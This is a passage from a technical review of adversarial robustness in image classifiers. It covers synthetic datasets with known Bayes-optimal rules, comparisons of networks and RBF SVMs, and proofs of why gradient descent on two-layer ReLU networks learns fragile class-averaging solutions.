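where μ is an average image, *z* is a short list of random numbers, *A* turns those numbers into pixel patterns, and η is independent noise with standard deviation σ at each pixel. The list has 10 numbers for faces and 6 for digits, so apart from the noise the images lie on a flat surface with very few dimensions. A mixture uses many of these flat pieces to cover a curved surface, much as small tiles can cover a dome. For each class of digit, Richardson and Weiss used 25 pieces. For faces, they used one piece per 1,000 training images.

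They fitted a separate mixture to the real images of each of the two classes and then sampled new training and test images from these mixtures. They could calculate any image's probability density under each mixture and so apply the Bayes-optimal rule exactly.

Twelve of the datasets contain faces modeled on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each of these covers one attribute, such as smiling or wearing eyeglasses. The other three each contain a pair of MNIST digits: 0 and 6, 2 and 7, or 4 and 5. The images are somewhat blurred, but they retain much of what separates the real classes. For five of the attributes, networks trained on synthetic faces were on average only 5 percentage points less accurate on real photographs than networks trained on real ones.

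### When the optimal rule is robust

Whether the optimal classifier is robust depends on how much each class varies in the directions where it varies least. In the simplest case, the classes are two round Gaussian clouds with the same narrow spread and centers a distance *d* apart. The optimal boundary lies halfway between the centers, so almost every point stays on the correct side after any change shorter than *d*/2. Richardson and Weiss point out that this holds in any number of dimensions.

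They prove a similar result for mixtures of factor analyzers in which σ is very small and equal for all pieces, and in which the pieces vary by the same amounts along their own surfaces. The log-density of an image under one piece then depends almost entirely on

−(distance from *x* to the surface)² / 2σ².

Since σ is the same for both classes, the optimal rule picks the class with the nearest surface. Let *d* now be the smallest distance between surfaces of different classes. An image starts almost on a surface of its own class and at least *d* from any surface of the other class. A change of length δ alters each of these distances by at most δ, so it cannot change the decision if δ is less than *d*/2. For mixtures, the proof also assumes that the pieces within a class are well separated.

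Unequal variances can make the optimal rule fragile. Suppose a single measurement has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. The optimal rule picks class 1 when the measurement is between about −0.03 and 0.03, and it is right nearly 99% of the time. But an attacker can push any member of class 1 out of that range by changing the measurement by little more than 0.03. Richardson and Weiss prove more generally that if class 1 has almost no variance in some direction and class 2 varies in every direction, then almost every member of class 1 is very close to the optimal boundary. When the classes are mixtures and every component of one has such a counterpart in the other, the problem affects almost every image.

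Each dataset has a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, σ is 0.01 for every piece. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one outlier piece with a σ of 0.5, centered near the average of all images. When attacks could make changes of any size, the mean l2 size of the change it took to alter the optimal classifier's decision fell from 3.3 in the symmetric version to 0.9 in the asymmetric one for male and female faces, from 3.1 to 0.8 for smiling, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6.

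For faces, changes with a mean size below 1.5 are almost invisible, while changes with a mean size around 3 are noticeable. The symmetric results also agree with the theory, since images in the male and female dataset are on average 6.2 from the nearest surface of the other class, and half of that is 3.1.

### What the trained classifiers learned

Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier on the symmetric datasets. The first was a convolutional network. The second was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin. The third was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a new image *x* as

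*f*(*x*) = Σ α<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> exp(−γ ‖*x* − *x*<sub>i</sub>‖²) + *b*.

The classifier compares the new image with stored training images *x*<sub>i</sub>, each of which counts toward its own label *y*<sub>i</sub> with a learned weight α<sub>i</sub>. The parameter γ sets how quickly a training image's influence decreases with its distance from the new image.

The table gives the mean l2 size of the changes that altered each classifier's decision on five of the datasets.

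| Symmetric dataset | Optimal rule | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On all 15 datasets, the network was 98% to 100% accurate but more vulnerable to attack than the optimal rule. The difference was much greater for faces than for digits. To succeed, attacks on the network had to be 70% as large as attacks on the optimal rule for the digits 4 and 5, but only 27% as large on the smiling task.

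Richardson and Weiss tried wider and deeper networks and longer training. They also increased the number of training images to one million, because Schmidt and colleagues had shown that robustness can require many more examples than accuracy. None of these changes noticeably improved robustness. A convolutional network was vulnerable to adversarial examples even on a much simpler task, where each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face.

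Adversarial training did not close the gap either. Richardson and Weiss used TRADES, a version with a setting for how much to weight robustness relative to accuracy. Only one of the settings they tried made the network robust, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal rule or the RBF SVM. Adversarial training fell short here even though a robust and accurate classifier was available, so some of the shortfall on real images may also come from the training method itself.

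The RBF SVM was more robust than the network on the same images, but less accurate. Its accuracy on the synthetic faces ranged from 86% for brown hair to 100% for two attributes. Still, for smiling it was 96% accurate and withstood changes more than twice as large as the network did.

The pattern was similar on real images. For five CelebA attributes, the network and the linear SVM were fragile, but only visible changes fooled the RBF SVM. The RBF SVM was less accurate than the network on all five, by 0.3 to 5 percentage points. Richardson and Weiss also trained classifiers on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer. The RBF SVM was again the most robust, but its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the network's.

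That loss makes the CIFAR-10 comparison ambiguous. If fragile patterns add accuracy that robust ones cannot, a classifier that ignores them should be more robust and less accurate, as the RBF SVM was. But low accuracy alone does not produce robustness, since the linear SVM was both the least accurate and the most fragile of the three. Richardson and Weiss add that they searched only minimally for good SVM settings and that real classes may have unequal variances. The case against the strong data claim therefore depends on the synthetic images, where the optimal rule is both accurate and robust.

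### Directions in which the images barely vary

The synthetic images test how a classifier behaves where it has seen no data. They vary with a standard deviation of only 0.01 in any direction away from the surfaces, so an attack of length 0.86 in such a direction ends up 86 standard deviations from anything in the training set. Richardson and Weiss report that all their adversarial examples lie off the surfaces.

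The optimal rule has definite answers 86 standard deviations out only because its designers specified Gaussian noise with the same σ for both classes. A finite training set contains no information about how the two classes' densities compare that far out. Suggala and colleagues had pointed out that equally accurate rules can differ in such regions, and here the network learned one that is fragile there.

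A theorem about a simpler case suggests how this could happen. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers training data that lie exactly on a flat surface inside a larger space. Standard gradient training produces a network whose output changes rapidly in directions perpendicular to the surface, so a small l2 change in those directions can fool it. With the same data, starting from smaller weights or adding l2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, makes the network more robust, so the network's behavior off the surface depends on the training method.

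*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) predicted that adversarial examples would become easier to find as the space around the data gained dimensions, and tested this on two synthetic datasets, one made of circles and one of planes. When the training points covered the circles or planes densely, a nearest-neighbor classifier correctly classified every adversarial example made for standard networks. Adversarial training with a much larger training set did not make a network as robust as the nearest-neighbor classifier.

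Low-dimensional structure in data can make a robust classifier possible, even though it can also allow a network to learn a fragile one. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in about 14 dimensions out of 784 and CIFAR-10 images in about 35 out of 3,072. They prove, for two families of low-dimensional data, that the Bayes-optimal classifier also comes to have the lowest possible error under attack if the mapping from the hidden variables to the image stretches distances enough. They also fit mixtures of factor analyzers to MNIST and attack the optimal classifier. The increase in its error under attack shrinks as the number of pixels grows relative to the number of hidden dimensions.

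The optimal rule for the symmetric datasets doesn't use fragile patterns, so these datasets don't fit the strong data claim that an accurate classifier needs them. One could still blame the data for failing to constrain the classifier, and images with more variation away from the surfaces might well have produced a more robust network. But the learning algorithm lacked a preference for rules that change slowly away from the data, and a learner can have that preference without new data.

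The experiment covers only a narrow range of networks. Richardson and Weiss used a reference network from CleverHans, a software library for testing attacks, and varied its size up to about 20 layers. They trained it with one optimizer, Adam, and left most other settings at their defaults. Their results show that this kind of network misses the robust rule, but not that every network would.

### Whether the RBF SVM is really robust

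The comparison also depends on the attack working equally well against every classifier. An RBF SVM is hard to attack with gradients when γ is large, because far from all training images every exponential term in its score is close to zero, so the score is nearly constant and its gradient is also close to zero.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained two RBF SVMs on the same two-dimensional data, and both had 100% test accuracy. A gradient attack led two test points straight to the decision boundary when γ was 100, but when γ was 10,000 the same points either moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. On handwritten digits and spam emails, a small decrease in γ could cause a sudden jump in the attack's success rate. A high γ protects against this attack, but there may still be adversarial examples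 nearby that the attack cannot find.

Richardson and Weiss chose the highest γ that still gave high accuracy, which is where this problem is most likely. There is a sign of it in their results on the symmetric eyeglasses dataset, where the RBF SVM classified every unaltered image correctly and still classified 22% correctly after the attack. Since the attack had no size limit, it should have succeeded every time, if only by turning one face into another. The mean sizes in the table exclude these failures. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of their tests with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack and got similar sizes, but that attack also follows gradients.

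The closest later test is more favorable to kernel machines, the family of classifiers that includes the RBF SVM. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks on five sets of real images. It used AutoAttack and an attack that needs only a classifier's outputs, which flat gradients would not hinder in the same way. It found little sign that flat gradients were hiding adversarial examples. The kernel machines were generally more robust than networks with standard training, in some cases by 40 percentage points on tasks with many classes and by 70 on tasks with two. The median Fashion-MNIST image needed a larger change to fool one of the kernel machines than to fool an adversarially trained network.

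The kernel machines' advantage did not extend to every dataset. On CIFAR-10, LeNet, a small convolutional network, was about as robust as the kernel machines against l2 attacks and more robust against l-infinity attacks. Yadav and colleagues also cite earlier work that found SVMs with a Gaussian kernel (another name for the RBF kernel) were not robust, and they claim robustness only for properly tuned ones. Their results make it more likely that the RBF SVM on the synthetic faces really was more robust than the network. But they worked with real images, for which nobody knows the optimal rule, so they could not tell how much more robust the networks could have been.

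### Later datasets with known distributions

Nobody appears to have repeated Richardson and Weiss's experiment with modern networks, or with a generative model more realistic than their mixture of factor analyzers. Several later studies supply parts of such a test.

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, made synthetic versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn Gaussian random numbers into images by a reversible transformation. Because the transformation is reversible, the best possible error rate is the same for the images as for the Gaussian numbers, for which they could calculate it. They trained modern networks, including a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, and in some cases the networks came very close to the best possible accuracy.

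However, their comparison measured only accuracy, and the optimal rule's error rate does not determine its robustness. A reversible transformation can stretch some distances and shrink others, so two points that are far apart among the Gaussian numbers may become nearly identical images. Testing robustness would require attacking the optimal rule on the images themselves, as Richardson and Weiss did. The flow makes this possible because it gives the probability density of any image under each class.

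Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, measured robustness on simpler data. Their two classes come from uniform distributions that do not overlap, and even a decision tree separates them easily. They looked for errors with an evolutionary search that tries many small variations of a point without using gradients and accepts only points that could have come from the training distribution.

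Networks with over 99% accuracy still misclassified points close to nearly every test point unless the training set was extremely large. Robustness required almost a hundred times as many examples in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million examples were not enough. Madan and colleagues conclude that most points in high dimensions lie close to the true boundary between the classes, where a finite sample leaves the class uncertain.

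Another of their experiments points to the learning algorithm. They took a robust network trained on 100,000 examples in 20 dimensions and retrained it several times, changing one source of randomness at a time. The search found an error near only 8% of the points when they drew a new training set, 22% when they changed the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, and 99% when they changed the initial weights. The training set was thus large enough to produce a robust network, but whether training produced one depended on the initial weights.

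Madan and colleagues also rendered half a million images of three-dimensional objects, choosing the camera positions and lighting from known ranges. They could cause errors on 71% of the correctly classified images by moving the camera, changing its position by 1.83% on average. But the networks were only moderately accurate on these images, at about 75% for a standard ResNet. A small camera movement can also change many pixels by a large amount, so the result is hard to compare with attacks that limit how much the pixels change, and nobody has shown that an accurate rule for these images would resist such attacks.

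### Why the robust dataset gave a different result

Standard training produced fragile networks on the symmetric datasets but partly robust ones on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. Richardson and Weiss attributed the difference to their own images being a more challenging test. The two groups also differed in what they controlled.

The symmetric datasets guarantee that a robust and accurate rule exists, but they may still contain fragile patterns that predict the label. The linear SVM is evidence that they do, because it was 100% accurate on the smiling dataset but was fooled by changes with a mean size of only 0.58. Its weighted sum of pixels is therefore a useful but fragile feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. A network could learn similar patterns and be just as accurate as the optimal rule.

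Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove fragile patterns from the training images, which left fewer for standard training to pick up. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) points out that they did this with a network that was already robust. Standard training on the symmetric datasets had no such help in reaching a robust solution rather than a fragile one.

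The two groups also judged robustness against different baselines. Ilyas and colleagues called their network more robust than ordinary ones, although an l2 change of no more than 0.5 still caused an error on most images. Richardson and Weiss called their network fragile because the mean attack size was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the optimal rule. These numbers are not directly comparable because the two experiments used different images.

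## Why gradient descent picks a fragile two-layer network when a robust one exists

Richardson and Weiss showed that a trained network can miss a robust rule that its training data allow, but they did not explain why. Researchers have explained this for much smaller, two-layer networks, using data simple enough that they can write down both a robust solution and a fragile one and prove which one gradient descent finds.

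### Clusters with orthogonal centers

In Frei and colleagues' model, the data form *k* clusters in *d* dimensions. The cluster centers μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>k</sub> each have length √*d*, and in the simplest version they are at right angles. Each example is a cluster center plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 in each coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the labels give only an example's class, +1 or −1, not its cluster. The class "vehicle", for instance, might consist of separate clusters for trucks, ships and planes.

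Suppose *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 100, with 50 clusters in each class and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every center then has length 100 and is about 141 from every other center. The noise also typically has length 100, but it is spread over 10,000 directions and moves an example by only about 1 along any one of them.

Half the distance between two centers, about 71, is the upper limit on the perturbations any classifier can withstand. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that when perturbations can be this long, every classifier's error is at least the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is half in this example. They also prove that the Bayes-optimal classifier, which in effect picks the nearest center, withstands perturbations up to almost this length if the dimension is high enough. The strong data claim is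 false for these data because the most accurate classifier is also close to the most robust one.

### Two networks that fit the same data

A two-layer ReLU network computes

*f*(*x*) = Σ *v*<sub>j</sub> · ReLU(⟨*w*<sub>j</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>j</sub>).

Hidden neuron *j* measures how well the input lines up with its weights *w*<sub>j</sub> and adds a bias *b*<sub>j</sub>. The ReLU function keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative, which makes the neuron inactive. The sign of the output weight *v*<sub>j</sub> determines whether an active neuron pushes the output toward +1 or −1.

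Frei and colleagues construct a robust network with one neuron per cluster. Neuron *j* has weights 4μ<sub>j</sub>/*d*, a bias of −2, and an output weight equal to the cluster's label. On an example from its own cluster, the sum inside the ReLU is about 4 − 2 = 2. On any other example it is about −2, so exactly one neuron is active. With *d* = 10,000, each neuron's weight vector has length 0.04, so a perturbation needs a length of about 50 to turn off the active neuron or turn on another. Frei and colleagues prove a smaller bound, √*d*/8, for the general case.

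Two neurons are also enough to classify the clusters. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, define a feature-averaging network as one that computes, up to a constant factor,

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(⟨*M*<sub>+</sub>, *x*⟩) − ReLU(⟨*M*<sub>−</sub>, *x*⟩),

where *M*<sub>+</sub> is the sum of the positive class's centers and *M*<sub>−</sub> the sum of the negative class's. Each neuron points along the average of its class's centers and does not tell them apart. This works well on unperturbed examples. At a positive center the first term is 10,000 and the second is 0, and noise typically changes either sum by only about 700.

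An attacker can subtract a small multiple *a* of every positive center and add the same multiple of every negative one. Since the centers are at right angles, this perturbation is *a*√(*kd*) long. It lowers the first term from *d* to *d*(1 − *ak*/2) and raises the second from 0 to *dak*/2. The two terms are equal when *a* = 1/*k*, and the perturbation's length is then

√(*kd*) / *k* = √(*d*/*k*).

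In the example, this is 10, about a seventh of what the best classifier can withstand. The attacker moves the input by 1 unit along each of the 100 centers, no more than the noise does, but each move pushes toward the wrong class.

The alignment of an input with *M*<sub>+</sub> − *M*<sub>−</sub> is a useful, non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. So the weak data claim is true here, although a classifier can be accurate without this feature.

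### The max-margin problem and its KKT conditions

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) starts from a known result about implicit bias to find out which kind of network training produces. The result applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on networks whose decisions stay the same when all weights and biases are multiplied by the same positive number. The two-layer network above meets this condition.

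Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied what happens after such a network has learned to classify every training example correctly. If training continues on the logistic or exponential loss, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. They proved that the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions of the problem

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to *y*<sub>i</sub> *f*(θ; *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1 for every training example *i*,

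where θ is the list of all weights and biases. The aim is to find the smallest weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This is the same as finding the largest margin for weights of a fixed total size.

The first-order conditions are known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They require numbers λ<sub>i</sub>, one for each training example, such that

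θ = Σ λ<sub>i</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> *f*(θ; *x*<sub>i</sub>),

*y*<sub>i</sub> *f*(θ; *x*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ 1,

λ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0, and

λ<sub>i</sub> = 0 whenever *y*<sub>i</sub> *f*(θ; *x*<sub>i</sub>) > 1.

The weights are therefore a combination of the gradients at the training examples, and only examples exactly on the margin contribute. A set of weights that meets all four conditions is a KKT point. It isn't necessarily the best solution to the problem, or even the best one nearby.

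For a single hidden neuron, the first condition becomes

*w*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *c*<sub>ij</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> = Σ *c*<sub>ij</sub>,

where *c*<sub>ij</sub> is λ<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> if the neuron is active on example *i* and 0 if it is inactive. The same coefficients determine both the weights and the bias, and this rules out the robust network of Frei and colleagues. Suppose the training examples lie exactly at the centers. A neuron with weights 4μ<sub>j</sub>/*d* then has a total coefficient of 4/*d*, or 0.0004, on its own center and 0 on the others. Its bias would have to be 0.0004 too, but the robust network needs −2. Rescaling the neuron doesn't help, because it changes both numbers in proportion.

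### Why a large margin can leave inputs near the boundary

Vardi and colleagues give an example in which a network has a large margin in the space of weights while its training examples lie close to the decision boundary. The training set has *d* examples, half of them positive and half negative. Each example has length √*d* and lies along its own coordinate axis. Two networks, both with one neuron per example and output weights of +1 or −1, output exactly +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one.

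| For *d* = 10,000 | Network with biases | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron *j* | 2*x*<sub>j</sub>/*d* | *x*<sub>j</sub>/*d* |
| Bias of every neuron | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Perturbation size | No change of decision below 50 | 2.83 is enough to turn an output of 1 into −1 |

The network without biases has the larger margin in the space of weights because it produces the same outputs with smaller weights, but it is far more fragile. Each training example lies exactly at the activation threshold of the 9,999 neurons that belong to other examples. The attacker adds 0.04 to each of 5,000 coordinates, which slightly activates all 5,000 neurons of the opposite class, and their combined output exceeds that of the correct neuron.

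A bias of −1 prevents this by keeping those neurons well below their thresholds. However, the biases account for about half of the first network's sum of squares, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to keep the weights and biases small. The second network is fragile even though each of its neurons detects a single example, so a network can be fragile without any averaging.

### What happens in the limit of long training

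Vardi and colleagues prove that for nearly orthogonal training examples, every KKT point is fragile. They assume that all *m* training examples are √*d* long, that each class has at least a share *c* of them, and that

*m* ≤ (*d* + 1) / (3(*p* + 1)),

where *p* is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different examples. A single vector in the direction Σ *y*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub> then changes the network's decision on every training example when the attacker subtracts it from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Its length is of order √(*d*/(*c*²*m*)). A robust network exists for the same data, with a radius of order √*d*.

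For a positive example, the proof has three steps. First, the KKT conditions and the near-orthogonality of the data imply that the network's output is exactly 1, so lowering it by 2 is enough to reach −1. Second, the perturbation never increases the contribution of a positive neuron, because that neuron's weights combine positive examples with a plus sign and negative examples with a minus sign. Third, the perturbation raises the sum inside every negative neuron. Some of these neurons may start inactive, but the conditions on the bias keep them from being far below their thresholds. The first part of the perturbation activates them, and the rest lowers the output to −1.

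The bound on *m* keeps the training set smaller than the dimension, and the theorem covers only training examples. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments with up to *d*<sup>1.5</sup> random points. At least 92% of the examples were on or near the margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √*d* changed the decision on all of those. Networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally fragile. However, they trained the networks for an unusually long time, until the loss was below 10<sup>−30</sup>.

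Frei and colleagues extended the theorem to data drawn from *k* clusters, so that it covers large training sets and unseen test examples. They assume the training set has at least *k* ln²*d* examples, enough to include every cluster, but is not enormous relative to the dimension. With high probability, every KKT point then classifies new examples almost perfectly, but a perturbation of order √(*d*/(*c*²*k*)) changes its classification of almost all of them, where *c* is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. The result holds for any number of neurons and any initial weights, if training reaches a low enough loss.

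A linear classifier with weights Σ *y*<sub>j</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>/*d* gives the intuition. Its output at each center is 1 or −1, and its weight vector has length √(*k*/*d*), so a perturbation of length √(*d*/*k*) is enough to cancel the output. Near any given example, the robust network responds only to changes along one center, while the linear classifier responds to changes along all *k*. Frei and colleagues show that under the KKT conditions, the positive neurons have large components along every positive center, and the negative neurons along every negative one. A trained ReLU network is therefore about as sensitive to perturbations as the linear classifier.

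The proof works only if the centers are very far from overlapping. With a noise level of 1 and 100 clusters, the stated assumption requires more than 8 billion dimensions, so the example with *d* = 10,000 illustrates the geometry but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

Frei and colleagues also compare the trained network with the nearest-neighbor rule. If the noise has a standard deviation of only 1/√*d*, both are accurate, but fooling the nearest-neighbor rule takes a perturbation of order √*d*. So a different learning algorithm can find a robust classifier from the same training data.

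### How small initial weights lead to averaging

The theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues describe where training ends up after infinite time, and convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow. Li and colleagues instead followed gradient descent through a finite number of steps and identified the network it reaches.

They trained the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network on the logistic loss, with fixed output weights, a small learning rate η and very small random initial weights. After on the order of 1/η steps, every positive neuron's weights are close to a multiple of *M*<sub>+</sub>, every negative neuron's weights are close to a multiple of *M*<sub>−</sub>, and the biases are still small. The network classifies new examples almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy is nearly zero against perturbations of length on the order of √(*d*/*k*). With equal classes, the proof uses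 a perturbation of length 4√(*d*/*k*). These properties persist for a number of steps that grows exponentially with roughly √*k*.

The averaging begins in the first steps. Since all the weights start out tiny, the network's output is close to zero on every example, so every example has almost the same influence on the gradient. If a neuron has a positive output weight, gradient descent moves its weights toward the positive examples on which it is active and away from the negative ones. Because the noise vectors are as long as the cluster centers, such a neuron starts out active on some examples from every cluster. The first step is so much larger than the initial weights that it overrides the neuron's initial direction, and Li and colleagues prove that every neuron with a positive output weight is then active on every positive training example.

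From then on, all the positive clusters contribute about equally to the neuron's updates. If the network's output on one cluster is lower than on the others, the loss there is larger, so that cluster contributes more until its output catches up. The neuron's components along the positive centers therefore grow together, roughly as log(ηt) after t steps.

Like Frei and colleagues' theorem, the proof requires far more dimensions than clusters, with *d* at least of order *k*<sup>10</sup>. In experiments, averaging appeared under much weaker conditions, with 10 clusters, 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 examples and 100 steps. Increasing the number of examples to 50,000 did not eliminate it, and it also persisted when the cluster centers had unequal lengths or were not quite at right angles.

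Li and colleagues also report that averaging requires small initial weights and a small learning rate. A network with larger initial weights can avoid averaging early in training and still end up fragile, because Frei and colleagues' theorem covers any initial weights.

### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal kept the clustered data and changed the activation function. They rescaled the data so that each center has length 1, which turns the perturbation sizes of 10 and 71 into 0.1 and 0.71. Their polynomial ReLU network, or pReLU network, computes

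*f*<sub>p</sub>(*x*) = Σ *v*<sub>j</sub> · ReLU(⟨*w*<sub>j</sub>, *x*⟩)<sup>p</sup> / ‖*w*<sub>j</sub>‖<sup>p−1</sup>.

With *p* = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU network without biases. For an input of length 1, a pReLU neuron's output equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cos<sup>p−1</sup> of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A larger *p* therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that aren't closely aligned with its weights.

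This changes which directions the neurons learn. Early in training, a positive center pulls on an active positive neuron with a strength proportional to cos<sup>p−1</sup> of the angle between them. Suppose the neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one center and 0.3 with another:

- With *p* = 1, both centers pull equally hard. The neuron's lead toward the first center shrinks in relative terms, and it ends up pointing along the average.
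- With *p* = 2, the first center pulls twice as hard, so the two-to-one ratio stays the same.
- With *p* = 3, the first center pulls four times as hard. The lead grows until the neuron points at the first center alone.

The power also changes how small responses add up. Suppose each neuron points at one center and has no bias, and an attacker moves an input by 2% of a center's length toward each of the 50 centers in the opposite class. In the example with *d* = 10,000, this perturbation has a length of about 14. In an ordinary ReLU network, the 50 responses add up to 100% of the correct neuron's output and cancel it. With *p* = 3, each response is 0.02 cubed as a fraction of that output, and the 50 add up to 0.04%.

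Min and Vidal proved in 2024 that an ideal pReLU network with one neuron per center withstands perturbations close to the maximum. They proved only part of the argument that training finds such a network and left the rest as a conjecture, which their experiments supported. With ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons learned the two class averages when *p* was 1 and all ten centers when *p* was 3.

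They also tried pReLU on real images. On MNIST, they trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones, so each class contained five different digits. Robust accuracy increased with *p*, and ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the cluster theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. Higher *p* also improved accuracy and robustness on features that a pretrained network had extracted from Caltech256 photographs.

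In a 2025 paper, Min and Vidal proved the conjecture for *p* above 2, under certain conditions. If the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow reaches a network that withstands nearly the largest perturbation any classifier could. The proof assumes the squared loss and the same number of examples from each cluster. It also assumes that at least one neuron starts closest to each center and none starts near the border between two centers' regions. Random initial weights in high dimensions do not meet this last condition, but in experiments they led to the same robust network after a delay.

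An experiment in the 2025 paper also isolates the learner's effect unusually well. Without the division by ‖*w*<sub>j</sub>‖<sup>p−1</sup>, the network can still represent exactly the same functions, because rescaling the output weights can compensate. Min and Vidal trained both versions with *p* = 3 on the same 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The version with the division was about as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, but the version without it was not robust. The versions differed only in how the weights encode a classifier, and hence in the path that gradient descent takes, since the data and the set of available classifiers were the same.

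The pReLU network also lost its robustness when Min and Vidal used much larger initial weights. Small initial weights therefore help make a pReLU network robust, even though they lead an ordinary ReLU network to average.

### Changing the labels

Li and colleagues kept the same inputs and ReLU function but gave the learner finer labels. Each training example is now labeled with the one of the *k* clusters it came from, and the network has one output per cluster, each with its own hidden neurons. A softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. To classify an example as positive or negative, the network adds up the probabilities of the clusters in each class.

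Gradient descent with small initial weights then aligns the neurons for each output with the center of that output's cluster. The resulting classifier is almost perfectly accurate and withstands perturbations of order √*d*, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

This is because clusters in the same class no longer pull on the same neurons. With binary labels, the truck, ship and plane clusters all pull a "vehicle" neuron toward themselves. With cluster labels, only trucks pull the "truck" neurons, and every other cluster, including ships and planes, pushes them away. At the start of training with 100 clusters, the network assigns each cluster a probability of 1%. A truck example that activates a "truck" neuron then pulls it with a strength of 0.99, while an example from any other cluster that activates it pushes it away with a strength of 0.01.

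A fragile network can also fit the finer labels, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues give an example in which the neuron for cluster *j* points along μ<sub>j</sub> plus the sum of all the centers in its class. With *d* = 10,000 and *k* = 100, the correct output at a center is 20,000, the outputs for the other clusters in its class are 10,000, and those for the opposite class are 0. The network therefore identifies the cluster correctly, with almost zero training loss. But the class sum makes every neuron sensitive to all the centers in its class, so the attack on the averaging network also works on this one, with a perturbation of length about 20. Gradient descent avoids this solution because its implicit bias favors robustness here.

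Li and colleagues also found that finer labels improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks.

### Attributing the vulnerability

The table gives the size of the smallest perturbation that makes each solution fail at a positive center, for *d* = 10,000 and 50 clusters in each class. The figures don't account for noise, and those for cluster labels assume outputs large enough for the softmax to pick the largest one almost every time.

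| Solution | Perturbation size | Does training find it? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, class averages | 10 | Yes, with binary labels and small initial weights |
| ReLU, one neuron per cluster, no biases | 14 | No, with binary labels and small initial weights |
| ReLU, one neuron per cluster, biases of −2 | 50 | No, because it violates the KKT conditions |
| pReLU with *p* = 3, one neuron per cluster | 71 | Yes, with binary labels and small initial weights |
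| ReLU with cluster labels, one center per output | 71 | Yes, with small initial weights |
| ReLU with cluster labels, class sum added to each center | 20 | No, although it fits the labels |

Changing either the activation function or the labels removes the vulnerability, so it arises from the combination of binary labels and ordinary ReLU training.

The pReLU network is stronger evidence for the algorithm claim than the cluster labels are, because it learns from the same training set. The claim requires that a workable learner can find a robust, accurate classifier from the same data. Cluster labels change the training set, but a learner could make these finer labels itself from the original inputs. In high dimensions, two examples from the same cluster have an inner product of about *d*, and two from different clusters have a much smaller one, so a learner could group the examples by comparing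 them in pairs. Standard training did not use this information, although the binary training set contained it.

Adversarial training can also extract some of this information. On data with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, Li and colleagues got the best results with a training budget of 40, close to half the distance between two centers. The neurons partly separated the clusters, and the network was much more robust than with standard training, but slightly less robust than with cluster labels.

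The cluster model also weakens one argument that vulnerability comes from the data, namely that adversarial examples transfer between networks. In Frei and colleagues' theorem, the harmful perturbation depends only on the cluster centers and their labels, so the same perturbation works against every network that gradient flow can converge to. Adversarial examples therefore transfer between all these networks, even though the data allow a robust classifier.

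### Slow progress toward a robust limit

Even when the limit of training is robust, gradient descent may take a very long time to get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a tiny problem with one negative example at −1, one positive example at +1, and the two-neuron network

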